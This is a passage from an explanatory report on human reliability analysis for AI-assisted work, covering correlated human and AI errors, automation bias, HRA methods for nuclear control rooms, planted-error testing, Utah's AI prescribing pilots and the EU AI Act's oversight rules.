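Errors can coincide even when nobody defers to anyone. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes the point about pairs of AI models, which may agree more than chance predicts simply because both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones. The same applies to a person and an AI. In the 10,000 hypothetical cases, suppose 1,000 are hard. The AI gets 11 percent of the hard cases wrong and 1 percent of the easy ones, which makes 200 errors. The reviewer misses errors in 32 percent of the hard cases and 2 percent of the easy ones, which averages 5 percent across all cases. The number of AI errors that pass is then:

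110 × 0.32 + 90 × 0.02 = 37

Difficulty alone has raised the figure from 10 to 37, the same figure that moderate dependence gives in THERP. Hiding the AI's answer until the reviewer had decided would not prevent these errors, but sending the hard cases to a specialist might.

A second AI is a doubtful substitute for an independent reviewer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, although chance would give one third. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. The 60 percent figure does not measure how often both models are wrong, so an analyst cannot use it for m. But it does suggest that if one model checked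 another's work by answering the same question, comparing their answers would miss about 60 percent of their joint errors.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even closer agreement among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose errors on 568 forecasting questions correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. This is weaker evidence of shared flaws than it appears, because the researchers measured error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. If three forecasters gave every event a 30 percent chance, their errors would correlate perfectly, even if 30 percent was the best forecast anyone could make.

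The problem is larger when one model serves thousands of people. Suppose 1,000 clinics ask an AI about a similar case on the same day, and it is wrong 2 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, about 20 clinics will get a wrong answer, and the number will nearly always be between 10 and 30. If the model gives every clinic the same answer, there is a 98 percent chance that no clinic gets a wrong answer and a 2 percent chance that all 1,000 do. The average is 20 in both cases, but a hospital could cope with scattered errors more easily than a country could cope with 1,000 at once. When the shared answer is wrong, a doctor who phones a colleague at another clinic would hear the same mistake.

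Risk analysts call this a common cause failure, in which one cause disables several safeguards together. Bye asks whether AI will bring common causes that nobody has thought of yet. One advantage of a shared model is that a developer who learns of the error from one clinic can correct it for all of them.

### Who checks when the AI is the better judge

GPT-6 Astra failed one problem, which no agent solved and whose solution involved some play on the terms of the question. The physicists who marked its answers at first thought it had failed several more. When Chandra and colleagues looked more closely and consulted the experts who had supplied those problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. After the experts corrected them, Astra's answers proved right.

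A rule that the expert's answer always stands would have overridden a correct answer in each of those cases. In the hypothetical example, too, the rule would override more correct answers than it protected. Suppose the reviewer works out every case unaided and gets 5 percent wrong, independently of the AI's 2 percent, and that the two give the same answer whenever both are wrong. They would disagree 680 times, with the AI right in 490 of those cases and the reviewer in 190.

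| How the disagreements end | Errors left in 10,000 cases |
|---|---|
| The person's answer always stands | 500 |
| The AI's answer always stands | 200 |
| Someone investigates and always finds the right answer | 10 |

The third row shows why a less accurate person can still improve on a more accurate AI. The person's answer helps flag cases that need another look. However, removing 190 errors takes 680 investigations, and nobody will settle every dispute correctly.

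The physicists had a reason to re-examine a solution when Astra's answer differed from it. But if an expert and the AI had made the same mistake, their answers would have matched and the benchmark would have counted a success. Some of the experts had used AI tools to help solve their problems, so shared mistakes are possible.

Doctors' wrong overrides may already matter more than the AI errors they miss. In the 2025 trial in Pakistan, trained doctors got about 10 percent of their first-choice diagnoses wrong even when the chatbot's advice was sound. In 10,000 cases, an AI with a 2 percent error rate would give bad advice in 200. If doctors still got 10 percent wrong when the advice was good, they would misdiagnose 980 of the other 9,800. Some doctors in the trial never consulted the advice, so part of that total would come from ignoring the aid rather than overriding it.

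People and AI can also check each other. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a person and several AI agents ran X-ray experiments together. The agents caught the person's slips, such as naming the wrong data folder and giving a value off by a factor of ten. The person inspected the results as an additional check on whether they made physical sense. Between 59 and 68 percent of corrections involved at least two participants. These records cover only errors that somebody noticed, so they cannot give a value for m. They do suggest that a person adds most when they can see something the AI can't, and that comparing their overall accuracy may miss this.

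### Tasks without a procedure

THERP's tables suit tasks that an analyst can break into a list of steps. An analyst can't do this when a doctor asks a chatbot an open question or a regulator asks for a summary of a safety report.

An AI aid's error probability depends on whether the analyst measures it per statement or per summary. If a summary contains 100 statements and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10 percent. The analyst could therefore report an error probability of 0.001 or 0.1 for the same system. The analyst also needs to know which errors matter, just as Rook had to separate missing solder joints from harmless holes. Omissions are harder to count, because there may be no list of everything the summary should have included.

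Chandra and colleagues had to turn even the physics answers into numbers before marking them, to avoid arguments over equivalent formulas. Two questions still did not fully specify their conventions, so the researchers had to accept more than one answer. They also note that a calculation with a checkable answer comes late in research, after somebody has chosen a theory and asked a good question about it. An error rate for the calculation gives little information about those earlier choices.

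An analyst can sometimes define a bounded task within an open one. For example, "summarise this patient's history" has no clear error probability, but a hospital could estimate one for "include every recorded drug allergy" by counting successes and failures. The estimate would cover only that part of the job. THERP's figure for omitting an item from a written procedure could not replace this count, because it describes human workers doing a different task.

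### Attempts to extend the methods

*The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (2023) listed a joint analysis of AI failure and human error among the gaps in research. Since then, HRA specialists have disagreed about how much of their method has to change.

Bye thinks existing methods can still analyse the human part, because most modern ones start from what the person has to do, which may not depend on whether the automation contains AI. Skogstad and colleagues agree that an analyst could fit an AI into existing performance shaping factors (PSFs), for example as part of the interface or the complexity of the task. But they object that nobody chose the multipliers for those factors with AI in mind, and they would prefer new task types and new factors. They also worry that an analyst could easily overestimate the reliability of a person who is formally in charge but intervenes so rarely that they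 no longer notice when they should. These positions are compatible. A crew still has to detect, understand, decide and act, so analysts can keep those categories but need to replace the numbers attached to them.

Two web pages from 2026 describe how to do this calculation for nuclear control rooms. *HRA Methods Compared for AI-Assisted Operations* recommends using ATHEANA first to find situations in which AI advice would make a wrong action look right, then IDHEAS to work out how the failure would happen, and finally SPAR-H to estimate its probability. *Report 5* adds two branches to the event tree, one for whether the AI's recommendation is correct and one for whether the operator follows it. These branches produce the two terms of the joint error formula. SPAR-H is hard to apply here because its dependence model links one human action to the next and does not account for a recommendation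 between them.

Both pages favour adding the AI to the teamwork function in IDHEAS. This may not be a natural fit, because IDHEAS uses that function for coordination between separate teams, whereas an operator who believes a wrong recommendation has failed to understand the situation or chosen the wrong plan. Both pages describe all their probabilities as illustrative because, as of April 2026, there were no measurements of operators using AI advice in nuclear settings.

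Other researchers have built HRA into the aid itself. *NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that guides operators through procedures on a control room's screens. One part simulates how long the operator will need, and another uses a language model and the IDHEAS method to estimate the chance of an error. A Bayesian network combines the two estimates. If the risk is too high, the system can only make suggestions, which the operator has to approve.

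The researchers tested the system on a reactor simulator with three graduate students, although the paper later refers to six participants. The predicted times matched the students' recorded actions, and the workload estimates agreed with questionnaires. The researchers did not report how often people accepted a wrong recommendation, so the test gives no value for m. The design is also a problem because the system asks for human approval when it has just estimated that the operator is overloaded or likely to err, which is when approval is worth least.

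A related study, *TEAM-SimHRA* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026), replaces the operators with language models. Three AI agents played the crew at Three Mile Island and at Chernobyl, with a supervisor who could put pressure on subordinates. The simulations passed 43.5 and 52.6 percent of the checks for realism, respectively. The simulated crew at Three Mile Island took 134.8 minutes to correct its misunderstanding of the plant's condition, close to the 138 minutes the real crew took. But the run lasted only about 150 minutes and followed a fixed timeline, and another agent secretly corrected any crew member who recovered implausibly early. The close match is therefore weak evidence that the method could predict an accident that has not happened. The simulated crews also had no AI aid, so the study does not address how people respond to one.

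Researchers have also tried using AI to do the analyst's job. In *From Checklists to Chatbots*, Hildebrandt and Arigi (2025) asked Claude Opus 4.1 to write accident scenarios and then analyse them with IDHEAS. Two experts in the method reviewed the result. According to the paper, the model mixed up concepts from different methods, left out required steps of the task analysis and identified the human failure events poorly. Newer models may do better, but even a flawless analysis would need a source of error rates.

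Experiments with operators are the most direct source of data for the joint formula. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) describes one that compared four ways of supporting people in a control room and looked for behaviour that predicts a correct response to an alarm. To estimate the terms in the formula, researchers would also have to give operators both right and wrong advice and record how they responded to each. The NRC lists dependence and errors of commission among the main gaps in its data on human reliability. An operator who follows a wrong recommendation commits an error of commission that depends on the AI's error, so the missing data are the ones needed to estimate m.

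## Designing AI-aided work to catch errors

Safety engineers would rather remove a hazard by design than rely on warnings and training. The same preference suits work that people do with AI advice. Ideally, the designer makes an error impossible. Otherwise, they can make errors easier to see, make the person's check more independent of the AI, or limit the harm from errors that nobody catches.

### Removing the chance of error

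The device that Virgin Galactic added to SpaceShipTwo blocks the handle during critical phases of flight, whatever the pilot believes. The AI equivalent is a limit on what the aid can recommend. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes an AI from Nolla Health that prescribes for acne but can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. It therefore cannot prescribe isotretinoin capsules, an acne drug that causes severe birth defects. It can still choose the wrong cream or treat a rash that isn't acne.

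An organisation can also decline to use an aid where nobody could check its output. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, gives an example in AIhub's *Robust human organizations* (2019). Police in South Wales used face recognition at 15 public events and caught 234 people with outstanding warrants, but the system also raised 2,451 false alarms, about 91 percent of all its alarms. Staff at an event may have time to compare each face with the photograph on file, but Dietterich argues that an officer with a body camera would not have time while confronting someone who may be armed.

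### Showing when advice is doubtful or missing

Some wartime pilots trusted failed instruments because nothing on the dial showed the failure. An AI aid can also fail without any visible sign. Suppose an AI marks suspicious areas on scans but fails to process 1 scan in 200. If the screen shows an unmarked image both when the AI found nothing and when it never ran, radiologists will treat the unprocessed scans as ones the AI has cleared. A "not analysed" message would prevent this and take little effort to add.

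Uncertain advice needs a distinct display too. Communications of the ACM's *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* recommends showing well-calibrated confidence, meaning that answers marked 80 percent should be right about 80 percent of the time. Qazi and colleagues gave doctors a display of this kind, using traffic-light ratings. The doctors who saw the ratings did better, but they also saw the chatbot's general accuracy, so we can't tell from the trial which of the two helped.

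The lights may work less well in a clinic. They came from three other language models, and the researchers had planted the errors, so those models were not especially likely to make the same ones. But language models often make the same mistakes, so they may miss errors that a chatbot makes on its own. A green light on such an error could make a doctor less likely to question it.

### Explanations that people can check

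In Xu and colleagues' experiment, written explanations made people more likely to follow wrong melanoma predictions. *Who Does What?* cites a related finding by Steyvers and colleagues that explanations lead people to overestimate a language model's accuracy.

The format of the explanation also matters. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Some worked without AI, and the others saw a diagnosis from GPT-4 in one of three formats:

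| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working without AI | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (could be chance) | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses | 65% for the first choice | 2.5 points (could be chance) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

The last column shows that radiologists followed wrong advice about as often when it included step-by-step reasoning as when it gave only a diagnosis, so it doesn't support Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that the reasoning helps doctors find the AI's errors. The step-by-step advice was also right more often. A regression that adjusted for this still favoured the reasoning, but there was no significant advantage in the cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong. The evidence against the ranked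 list is stronger, although the results for each format rest on only four to seven wrong diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses makes a doctor less likely to think of others.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance on AI only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided. For example, a doctor can check a chatbot's diagnosis of anaemia in seconds if it points to the haemoglobin result, but still has to read the scan if the chatbot describes at length why a shadow looks like a tumour.

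### Recording a judgement before seeing the advice

A person who checks a valve before reading the technician's paperwork gives a more independent opinion. Designers can apply the same principle to AI by withholding its advice until the person has recorded a judgement. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, this did not improve accuracy and may have slowed doctors down. Doctors who judged first took an average of 688 seconds per case, 57 more than those who saw the chatbot's analysis first, though the difference could be due to chance. When the researchers excluded six doctors who had not followed the instructions, the difference grew to 92 seconds, or about 15 percent.

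Doctors readily accepted the procedure. Of those who judged first, 98 percent enjoyed working with the tool, but a third asked it no further questions, compared with a ninth of those who saw its analysis first. Nearly all the doctors in both groups said the AI's recommendations had increased their confidence, which is a drawback when a recommendation is wrong.

Even if a radiologist judges a blurred image before seeing the AI's prediction, the two opinions are not fully independent, because both come from the same image. A blood test would add more information than another look at that image. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes a study by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight and neglected the overlap between its information and their own.

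### Prompts that force people to think

Doctors and pilots have long used checklists and deliberate pauses to interrupt hasty decisions. Psychologists call these cognitive forcing functions. An AI tool may prompt users to consider another answer or to give a reason for accepting its advice.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites an experiment in which asking people why the AI might be wrong reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did. But people often found the most effective prompts frustrating or cumbersome, and such prompts don't always work. *AI Watchdog* reports that three of them failed to reduce bias among 373 people who judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among those who least enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?* cites studies in which forcing functions made automation bias worse or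 tired doctors with alerts.

A designer can save doctors time by prompting them only in doubtful cases. In an invented example, an AI makes 200 errors in 10,000 cases, and a 30-second prompt cuts the share of errors that doctors miss from 50 to 30 percent. Prompting in every case takes 83 hours and prevents 40 errors, or about two hours per error. If the designer can pick out 1,000 doubtful cases that contain half the AI's errors, prompting only in those takes about eight hours and prevents 20 errors, or 25 minutes per error. Doctors would probably also tolerate a prompt in one case out of ten better than a prompt in every case.

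### Planted errors and practice without the aid

A hospital also needs to know whether its own reviewers still catch errors a year after the AI arrives. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists across more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. At first the radiologists rejected 30 percent of the clots the AI flagged, but by the second year only 12 percent. Each radiologist's monthly workload nearly doubled over the period.

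The radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have been checking less. Patient deaths did not change, but a count of deaths would not reveal most missed errors. Follow-up scans are also inconclusive. When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot against the AI's advice, the radiologist and the AI agreed that there was no clot in 54 percent of follow-up scans within 30 days. The radiologist may have been wrong the first time, or treatment may have dissolved the clot.

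To help measure how often radiologists miss an AI's errors, a hospital could occasionally show them a case that the AI is known to have gotten wrong and record whether they notice. Airport security agencies do something similar with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. A few planted cases can expose a serious problem, because a radiologist who misses half the AI's errors has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of catching ten in a row. It takes longer to show that a radiologist is reliable, because they must catch 59 in a row before the hospital can be 95 percent confident that their miss rate is below 5 percent. At one planted case per working day, that takes about three months.

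Planted cases take time to read, and the hospital has to keep them out of patients' records. They may also improve doctors' checking. In the 1990s experiments, volunteers caught far more failures when the automation's reliability varied, but nobody has shown that occasional planted errors have the same effect on doctors.

Airlines inject faults into simulator sessions so that pilots stay able to diagnose problems and fly by hand. The equivalent for AI users is regular practice without the aid. The Polish colonoscopy study suggests that some doctors may need it, though neither that study nor the Norwegian one tested whether such practice prevents a loss of skill.

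Practising on patients without the AI could also harm them. In Norway, the less experienced doctors' detection rate was 7.6 percentage points higher with the AI than before it. If the AI caused the whole difference, working without it one day in ten would leave polyps undetected in about eight more patients per 1,000. Doctors could practise recognising polyps on recorded videos without that risk, but they would not practise handling the camera.

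### When the machine checks the person

Roscoe called the idea of machines monitoring people "disturbing" and "once radical", but thought it had become standard in system design because people are poor at keeping watch and tend to forget. With a spelling checker, for example, the writer does the work and the software looks for slips, so the writer stays in practice and doesn't have to watch a machine for rare failures.

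Everett and colleagues' trial included a version of this arrangement, in which the chatbot reviewed answers that doctors had already given. Those doctors scored 14.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than doctors without AI (confidence interval 6 to 23). In more than half the cases, the doctor's score on those decisions did not change after the review.

There is less evidence for systems that monitor operators for errors. In *The role of AI in detecting and mitigating human errors*, Gursel, Madadi and colleagues (2024) reviewed AI methods that classify past errors, predict new ones or recommend a response. They found the methods promising, but described those that recommend actions in real time as relatively new. The developers of NuHF-Claw tried it on only a few students, and the records of the X-ray experiments don't show how many slips the AI agents missed. When errors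 are rare, a monitoring system may also flag correct work far more often than it catches real errors.

Some cars also monitor their drivers. Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, warns drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. In the first fatal US accident involving Autopilot, in 2016, the driver was watching a film and had ignored several warnings, according to Kahn and colleagues. The American road safety regulator later examined nearly 1,000 crashes and found at least 13 fatal ones in which foreseeable misuse by the driver apparently played a role. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars for a software update that made the alerts more prominent and could suspend the steering feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Four months later the regulator began investigating whether the update was adequate.

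A driver can ignore a warning but not a suspension. Dietterich would go further and let AI systems halt operations when they detect a problem in the human team. This would suit a factory better than an aircraft, which cannot safely stop in the air. Every false alarm would halt correct work, so a monitor that can halt operations needs a much lower false-alarm rate than one that only gives advice.

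### What Utah can learn from 100 or 500 prescriptions

Utah's acne pilot limits harm by loosening supervision in stages. Bruce reports that a doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterwards until the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. Only the first stage can stop a wrong prescription before the patient gets it.

The number of patients also determines what the state can learn. As with the simulator crews, a run of n cases without an error rules out rates above 1 − 0.05^(1/n) with 95 percent confidence:

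| Cases reviewed without an error | Error rates ruled out |
|---|---|
| 100 | Above 3.0% |
| 250 | Above 1.2% |
| 500 | Above 0.6% |

An AI with a 1 percent error rate would have a 37 percent chance of getting through the first stage of 100 cases without an error. It would make an average of four errors in the next 400 cases. If reviewers found one error in all 500 cases, they could rule out only error rates above about 0.9 percent.

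These limits assume that the doctors notice every error. A doctor who sees the AI's choice before choosing may accept some of its mistakes. If the doctors caught only half of the errors, finding none in 500 prescriptions would rule out only error rates above 1.2 percent. Utah could check for missed errors by having a second doctor prescribe for some of the same patients without seeing the AI's answer.

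An error rate of 0.6 percent may be acceptable for skin creams, since most errors would cause irritation or delay finding a better treatment, but it would be far too high for a drug that could kill. The short list of treatments therefore probably protects patients more than the 500 reviews do.

The weekly sample has to detect any later decline, for example after the company changes its model. Suppose doctors check 50 prescriptions a week and the error rate rises from 0.5 to 2 percent. They would have a 64 percent chance of seeing at least one error in the first week, compared with 22 percent at the old rate, so they would need several weeks of results to tell a real decline from bad luck.

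Utah set different limits in an earlier pilot, in which an AI from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and about 10 percent after that. Counting each class separately makes sense because the AI could be reliable with one kind of drug and poor with another. Eleven of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter raising concerns about the renewal pilot, and the Utah Department of Commerce responded in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

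The acne pilot runs for 12 months under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). The agreement relaxes certain rules for the company and states that doing so is not an endorsement. Patients who suffer physical harm can generally still seek remedies under the laws it does not waive.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

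The EU's AI Act relies on human oversight for a much wider range of systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, and override or stop them. The design must also help overseers "remain aware" of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) believe this is the first EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly.

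The requirement isn't in force yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists start dates of 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses in areas such as education and asylum, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Lawmakers postponed the rules in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. By October, only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared.

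Being able to override or stop a system helps only if people notice that it is wrong, and knowing that it can make mistakes gives them limited help with noticing. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026) reports that warnings made people less likely to adopt an AI's bias themselves. But the doctors in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* had learned to question a chatbot's output and still did markedly worse when some of its advice was wrong. Training in the 1990s flight simulator also did not reduce errors of omission.

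Laux and Ruschemeier object that the duty concerning automation bias falls on the company that supplies the system, although the employer using it also controls some of the causes. A supplier can design a clear display but cannot give a busy caseworker more time. They also expect automation bias to be hard to prove in court, because for many decisions nobody knows the right answer. Planted cases would help, since the employer knows their answers in advance. Regulators could ask for the results, though Article 14 does not require such tests or set a maximum miss rate.

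The article has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for police and border authorities. As with checking a valve, a second checker adds much less protection if the two do not judge independently. Keeping them apart would prevent one from copying the other, but both would still start from the same suggested match.

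### Organisations with few accidents

In the 1980s and 1990s, Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts studied what they called high-reliability organisations, which ran dangerous systems with very few accidents. Dietterich summarises five practices that Karl Weick and two colleagues later identified in them. Staff report mistakes and near misses, and treat a lack of reports as a sign that they are not looking hard enough. They seek several interpretations of an unexpected event. A small group always tracks in detail what the system is doing. Teams practise responding to surprises, and anyone can halt operations.

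A hospital could apply the first practice by asking doctors to report wrong AI advice even when they caught it in time. These reports would not give an error rate, for the same reason that the wartime survey of pilots didn't, but they could show which errors to plant in tests. Dietterich also recommends using several different AI models so that a flaw in one does not determine the outcome. This works only to the extent that the models make different mistakes.

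Researchers disagree about whether other organisations can copy this success. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and affect each other too quickly for people to intervene. Scott Sagan compared the two views in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using accidents and false warnings involving American nuclear weapons, and found more support for Perrow's.

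The original researchers also started with successful organisations, so they could describe what these had in common but could not tell whether less successful ones did the same things. Some of the successes may be luck. An organisation that averages one major accident every 20 years has a 61 percent chance of going a decade without one. The US Navy adopted many of these practices after the Vincennes shot down an airliner in 1988, according to Dietterich, but it had no comparable fleet that kept the old procedures.

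Perrow's argument is a reason for designers to consider how quickly an AI's errors can spread. Within hours, a faulty update to a shared model can affect every clinic that uses it, before near-miss reports reach anyone who could act on them. Updating a few clinics first would give the developer time to find the fault. A clinic whose doctors still practise working without the AI could also switch it off for a day and keep seeing patients.
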